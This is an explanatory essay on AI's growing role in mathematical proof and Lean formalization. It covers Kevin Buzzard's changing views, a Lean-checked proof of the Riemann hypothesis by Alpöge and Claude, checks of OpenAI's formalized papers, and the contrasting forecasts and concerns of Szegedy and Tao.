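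Part of his project survives. He had promised his funders only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and Anthropic went well beyond that. But he still has definitions to add to mathlib, and he had also promised a document that would let people explore the modern proof, which differs from the one Anthropic used. His old complaint about the quality of AI-written Lean now comes down to the fact that Anthropic's code is not yet in a form mathlib would accept. In an October post, he and six co-authors, including Avigad, agreed that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally", a concession he would not have made a year before. They also warned that a rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

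### The Riemann hypothesis

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x grows roughly like √x, which is essentially the best possible. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a broader statement, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

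Eight days earlier, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially code written by AI. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language? Will the code compile? Is the theorem that it proves really that statement? And does the proof get through only because of a bug in Lean's kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities used his list as a template and had answered all four questions by the following day.

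The first was easy, because mathlib already had a vetted statement. For the second, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. The third matters because an altered definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could make the final theorem trivial. The people checking the proof therefore put the statement in a separate file that relied only on mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same one. For the fourth, they ran the raw proof through Lean's kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory.

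The theorem is true, and Buzzard's procedure was how people became sure of it so quickly. Buzzard's 2023 forecast is harder to judge, because it concerned a machine that would produce the proof at the press of a button, and Alpöge did much more than press a button. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge says that he set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and found the right setting for imitating it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

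One of Claude's contributions astonished him. Mathematicians settled an easier analogue of the hypothesis long ago, and one argument for it, due to Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at a point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a chain of constructions known as theta lifts. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he is not a neutral judge of who deserves the credit, although mathematicians do not usually give away credit for the Riemann hypothesis.

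Taken literally, the 2023 forecast still holds because a human expert supplied part of the strategy, but I doubt that reassures anyone who made the forecast.

Buzzard was skeptical because he had seen no evidence of language models having important mathematical ideas, but by Alpöge's account Claude had at least one. He was not unusually cautious. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035 just before the announcement, and in July it had been in the 2040s.

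Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

### Excitement, and the colleagues who do not share it

By then he had already set out his new position in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (1 October 2026). He wrote that language models were solving hard problems that humans could not, and that he was "extremely excited" about the future of the field. Many of his colleagues were upset, and he sorted their reactions into the first four of the five stages of grief.

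He put the Association for Human Mathematics under denial. Its members commit to not publishing AI-generated work and can choose to give up AI in research altogether. Peter Scholze, whose perfectoid spaces Buzzard had helped to formalize, is a member and has said that he will "die on that hill". Buzzard's example of anger was Vlad Lazic, who has written at length against AI in mathematics. Under bargaining he put an advisory group of senior mathematicians, including three Fields medallists, which had asked the AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models and to help pay for people to understand the results. His example of depression was a PhD student he knew who had been stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt, and who then wondered what the point of it all was.

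Buzzard insisted that he was not criticizing any of these people and that some of them would deny they were grieving. They would have a case, because calling a view a stage of grief explains why someone holds it without showing whether it is correct. Scholze, at least, has an argument, which is about elliptic curves. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. When Elkies and Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, they could explain geometrically where it came from. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations, and Scholze complained that nobody had learned anything from them.

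Buzzard largely agrees with this. He noted that the deepest AI proofs so far had come with a badly written paper or none. He also rejected the charge that mathematicians who talk about understanding are moving the goalposts, because the field's prizes had always rewarded insight as well as theorems. He disagrees with Scholze about what follows from this.

His own excitement goes back to the worry that led him to Lean in 2017. In the September post about Fermat, he looked forward to machines that would search the literature and flag every incomplete argument, including the ones "known to the experts". He particularly wanted to know whether his paranoia was justified about the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other fields. He now leads the £5 million Langlands Lab. A small example of this kind of refereeing came on the day of the Riemann announcement,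 when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page attempt at the same theorem that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

Mathematicians can verify ordinary papers this way too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own results. Introducing the post on his blog, Buzzard said he suspected he would not have believed it in 2024.

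### Four questions for 722 papers

Buzzard's remaining caution is in the four questions, which he wrote with a different set of results in mind. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each. Around 45% came with some Lean code, but not all of those could be treated as settled.

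By Xena's count, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard called an impressive achievement. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Buzzard had the impression that the company went ahead with the release before some formalizations were finished and included what it had. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believed that the code for another paper, on the homotopy hypothesis, had the same gap.

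A written proof and a Lean proof may use different arguments even when they prove the same statement. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is proved either way, but someone who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem holds is reading an argument that Lean never checked.

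For the second question, McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, though he admitted that he did not understand any of them. This check is useful but limited, because the file for paper 194 can compile without addressing Lech's conjecture. Comparator covers the third question, and its stricter "paranoid" mode covers the fourth. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

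Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, objected in Proofs and Prompts that believing a theorem because Lean has accepted it is basically an appeal to authority, and that he does not know a result is true until he has studied it himself. By that standard, hardly anyone knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Buzzard asks only for tests that a stranger can repeat, and he had no reason to think that OpenAI's code would fail the tests that had not yet been run.

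## How his forecasts compare with those of Tao and Szegedy

Christian Szegedy and Terence Tao both attached dates to their forecasts about AI and mathematics, and both expected more of AI than Buzzard did. Szegedy is a machine learning researcher who co-invented Inception, an influential design for image-recognition networks, and batch normalization, a common technique for training neural networks. He was a founding scientist at Elon Musk's company xAI and now works at Math, Inc., which builds AI systems for formal mathematics. Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, won a Fields Medal in 2006.

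### The forecasts and what happened

Szegedy's forecast was the boldest. Around 2021, he was warning of a "supermathematician", according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, Shwartz-Ziv and Roush's notes to a podcast interview with Szegedy, mentions his bet with the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would reach "superhuman mathematician level" by 2026.

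Tao's first prediction was vaguer. On a panel of prizewinners in 2014, he said that mathematicians might one day write papers in a language that software could convert into formal proofs, giving an error message wherever it could not follow a step. The moderator and the other laureates thought this preposterous, according to Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. In 2023 Tao was more precise, writing that he expected "2026-level AI, when used properly" to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research".

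| Forecast | Wording | Position in December 2026 | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy, bet with Chollet | AI at "superhuman mathematician level" by 2026 | AI systems have settled problems that defeated people for decades | The date is clear, but "superhuman" is open to argument |
| Tao, 2014 | "One day" computers may check papers | AI systems translate research papers into Lean | It came true, but it had no deadline |
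| Tao, 2023 | AI of 2026, "when used properly", as a trustworthy co-author | Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis | Largely right, though "when used properly" gives him some room |
| Buzzard, 2021 | No computer "all by itself" solves an open problem of mainstream interest within ten years | OpenAI's Sol has answered a question of Grothendieck's | Yes, once it is clear how much help Sol had |

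If Szegedy meant proving theorems, he has a good claim to have won. But mathematicians have no equivalent of a chess match to settle who is stronger, and their job includes more than proofs. Buzzard told Roytburg in July 2026 that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture showed that language models had the potential to become Szegedy's supermathematician eventually. He thought they still could not write a delicate 150-page proof, because they filled gaps with plausible material and had no reputation to lose. The Riemann proof came four months later and was vastly longer, although a human expert had set its direction.

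His other reservation was that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the ones they produce are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis is named after the man who posed it. So by July Szegedy had not won on the choice of questions.

Tao's 2023 forecast has proved the most accurate of the four, but Buzzard would not have disagreed with it. In 2022 he guessed that computers would soon be helping people to prove research-level theorems, which is close to what Tao predicted.

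### Who should write the definitions

Buzzard and Szegedy both thought that a language model combined with Lean would be far more reliable than one working alone. They disagreed about how to build the library such a system needs.

Szegedy's interest in a large library comes partly from how AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that succeed. Lean can check every attempted proof without a human, but only if someone has first stated the theorem in Lean. Szegedy talked on the podcast about making mathlib 100 to 1,000 times larger. At the pace of its first nine years, even the lower figure would take people about 900 years, so he wanted AI to translate the mathematics into Lean. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) describes autoformalization as the translation of mathematical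 concepts, a broader task than translating proofs. Min and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that AI systems should formalize whole theories, because a theorem often needs many connected axioms, definitions and lemmas before anyone can state it.

Buzzard replied in 2025 that AI-written definitions would be poor code, and that Lean would not detect errors in them. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, relayed Szegedy's answer to the second point in Huschenbeth's *How will autoproving impact math?* (2026), an online discussion. Szegedy's test of a definition is whether the theory built on it succeeds in the long term, meaning that people can prove everything they want to be true and nothing more.

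The mistaken definition of "prime" as "odd number greater than 1", which made it trivial to prove that infinitely many primes end in 7, would fail this test. Under that definition, nobody could prove that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, because 2 is not a product of such "primes" at all, and 15 can be written either as the single "prime" 15 or as 3 × 5.

This works well for a heavily used notion like "prime", but a definition that a researcher introduced last month may have only two or three theorems to test it.

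The classification of finite simple groups gives Szegedy's answer some support. According to Xena, the file with Axiom's formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a Lean library written by AI. Buzzard trusts the statement mainly because Axiom's system managed to prove it, which is essentially Szegedy's argument.

However, a successful proof would not fully verify the definitions. As textbooks usually state it, the theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list, so a proof shows that none is missing. But a definition that is too loose adds extra groups to the list and makes the theorem easier to prove. If one family on the list included every finite simple group, the proof would be trivial. Someone therefore still has to read the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions, or prove separately that the groups on the list have the properties they should,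 such as the right number of elements.

The Hodge conjecture has no proof that could help check its formal statement. The conjecture is roughly a claim about which features of a geometric object's shape come from smaller pieces of it defined by polynomial equations. Stating it requires the cycle class map, which assigns such a feature to each piece and is missing from mathlib. The proposed statement, submitted to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, adds this map and much else in more than 10,000 lines of extra code, any of which could contain a subtle error. People could test the definitions by using them to prove known cases, such as the one Lefschetz proved in the 1920s, but that would only reduce the risk, so Buzzard's objection still applies to open conjectures.

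Szegedy's own company directly tested his complaint about poor code. In February 2026 Math, Inc. produced a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which another team was already formalizing. Avigad, Buzzard and their colleagues call this an attempt to "hijack" the project. The original team soon found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and did the work properly, with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and his colleagues are hardly neutral, since several of them help run mathlib, but the original team did choose to write its own proof after being offered a finished one.

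AI systems have since become much faster. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, writes that the task went from possible to easy in six months. He and his collaborators formalized several research results in two or three weeks, including his 145-page paper with Vicol, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. On 4 November the company Axiom released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page online reference work on algebraic geometry. Algebraic stacks were among the definitions Buzzard had found missing a year before. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* calls the 16 million lines the largest reusable library of formal mathematics ever built. Szegedy was right about the speed, but the library is only a month old, and whether it is reusable depends on whether people outside Axiom build on it.

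### Conditions for formalizing everything

By the autumn, enthusiasts wanted to put all of mathematics into Lean. Asher (2026) argued in *Formalize everything, now!* that the technology was ready. IFP's *The Infinity Project* proposed a $112.5 million grant contest to do this within five years.

Buzzard and six co-authors answered such calls on 16 October with an even more optimistic timetable. According to Alonso, they estimated that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner. But they disagreed with the proposed approach and set ten conditions.

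They want new work to rely on managed libraries, mathlib above all, and to stay compatible with every version of mathlib and of Lean. Contributors should cover their subjects thoroughly, document and organize the code, and link it to the existing literature. They should also avoid duplication and prove theorems in general form. For example, a single theorem covers unique factorization for both whole numbers and polynomials with rational coefficients, so separate teams don't need to prove each case. Additions should get public review, and the code should be free, open-source and usable by other projects. The seven also ask people to be open to changes and to hold to their standards from the start, because they think leaving bad code to fix later is counterproductive.

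Their reason is that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is worth little unless people use it. They say a lousy formalization is worse than none. This is hard to reconcile with the sphere-packing story, in which the team discarded the bad code. Discarding code is harder once thousands of later theorems rest on its definitions, but AI systems may be able to repair those theorems too. The seven are more persuasive when they argue that once a company has nominally finished a subject, it will be harder for anyone to find the time or money to formalize it well.

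Buzzard had conceded a good deal to Szegedy by then. In 2025 he had planned for his group to write definitions by hand, but in the October post he asked for resources for Tau Ceti. Its developers want a coherent library of the highest possible quality, with AIs writing everything and humans setting the direction. Other AIs review the code. As far as Buzzard knew in November, though, its definitions of the sporadic groups still hadn't received the human reading that he thinks definitions need.

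Others support his insistence on expert readers. A week after the post, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide the building and maintenance of reusable formal libraries.

### Tao on proof and understanding

Buzzard and Tao were never so far apart, and Buzzard helped Tao get started with Lean. Tao had assumed that Lean would take months to learn, but Buzzard, who organized a workshop on computer-assisted mathematics with him, persuaded him to try it. Tao began in October 2023, with help from AI tools. He expected to formalize a simple 10-page proof in about a week, but it took nearly a month. He had to search mathlib even for the fact that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3.

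That November, Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved a well-known conjecture about sets of numbers with unusually few different sums. Within days Tao had invited volunteers to help formalize the proof. He split it into lemmas with five-line proofs so that anyone could claim one, whereas a lemma in an ordinary paper might take about 20 lines to prove. Lean checked each piece, so he didn't have to. Johan Commelin, one of Buzzard's co-authors, cautioned that the project had attracted so much help because of its high profile.

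Tao thought AI could work in the same way, with systems returning formal proofs of the easy pieces and people doing the hard ones. His opinion of the models was no higher than Buzzard's. Hartnett reports that they reminded Tao of overconfident undergraduates and did poorly at the frontier of research, where they had little data to learn from. In September 2024 he compared an OpenAI model to a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). But a helper who is often wrong can still be useful if Lean checks every five lines, and Buzzard's worry about one false step in 500 then matters much less. Tao later said, as quoted by The Decoder, that the amount of automation you can use before the results become slop is roughly proportional to how strict your verification is.

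Tao was as wary as Buzzard of announcements. In July 2025 he warned that the AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were hard to compare without knowing how much time and help each system had and how many attempts it made. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to that year's International Congress, makes the same complaint about most of the public evidence. Developers announce successes and leave out failures, and they often do not disclose the number of attempts or the computing used.

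The essay is mainly about what happens if AI can do research. Solving problems used to be a good proxy for the other goals of mathematics, because people developed techniques and trained students while solving hard ones. Tao thinks the proxy fails once machines can solve problems without serving those other goals. He describes five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has sped up the first two in many cases, so he expects a backlog of proofs waiting for the later stages.

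Better AI writing would not necessarily clear the backlog. Readers of a human proof can see where the difficulty is from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Tao calls this "natural friction" and fears that AI will remove it, leaving proofs that are easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young man, he learned how Jean Bourgain thought by working through his difficult papers.

By October Tao was blunter. In his lecture slides *Math 2.0* (2026), he accepts that AI can now solve many open problems, increasingly often for users with no special expertise. Most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with massive computing. He calls further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone "actively harmful". Tao had planned the lecture more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", and says recent events changed it significantly.

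In November he was still optimistic, telling a Harvard audience that the future was "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. He said AI could let mathematicians try one method on a thousand problems and see where it works, which would now take "a thousand grad students". He uses AI for most of his coding and literature searches but does the mathematics himself.

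In 2023 Tao was more optimistic than Buzzard about what AI would soon do. They now largely agree about that, though Buzzard sounds happier about it than Tao does. He told Roytburg that it was "a great time to be alive", and AI can help with the gaps and errors in the literature that have long worried him. Tao is more worried about correct proofs that nobody understands, which AI is making more common.
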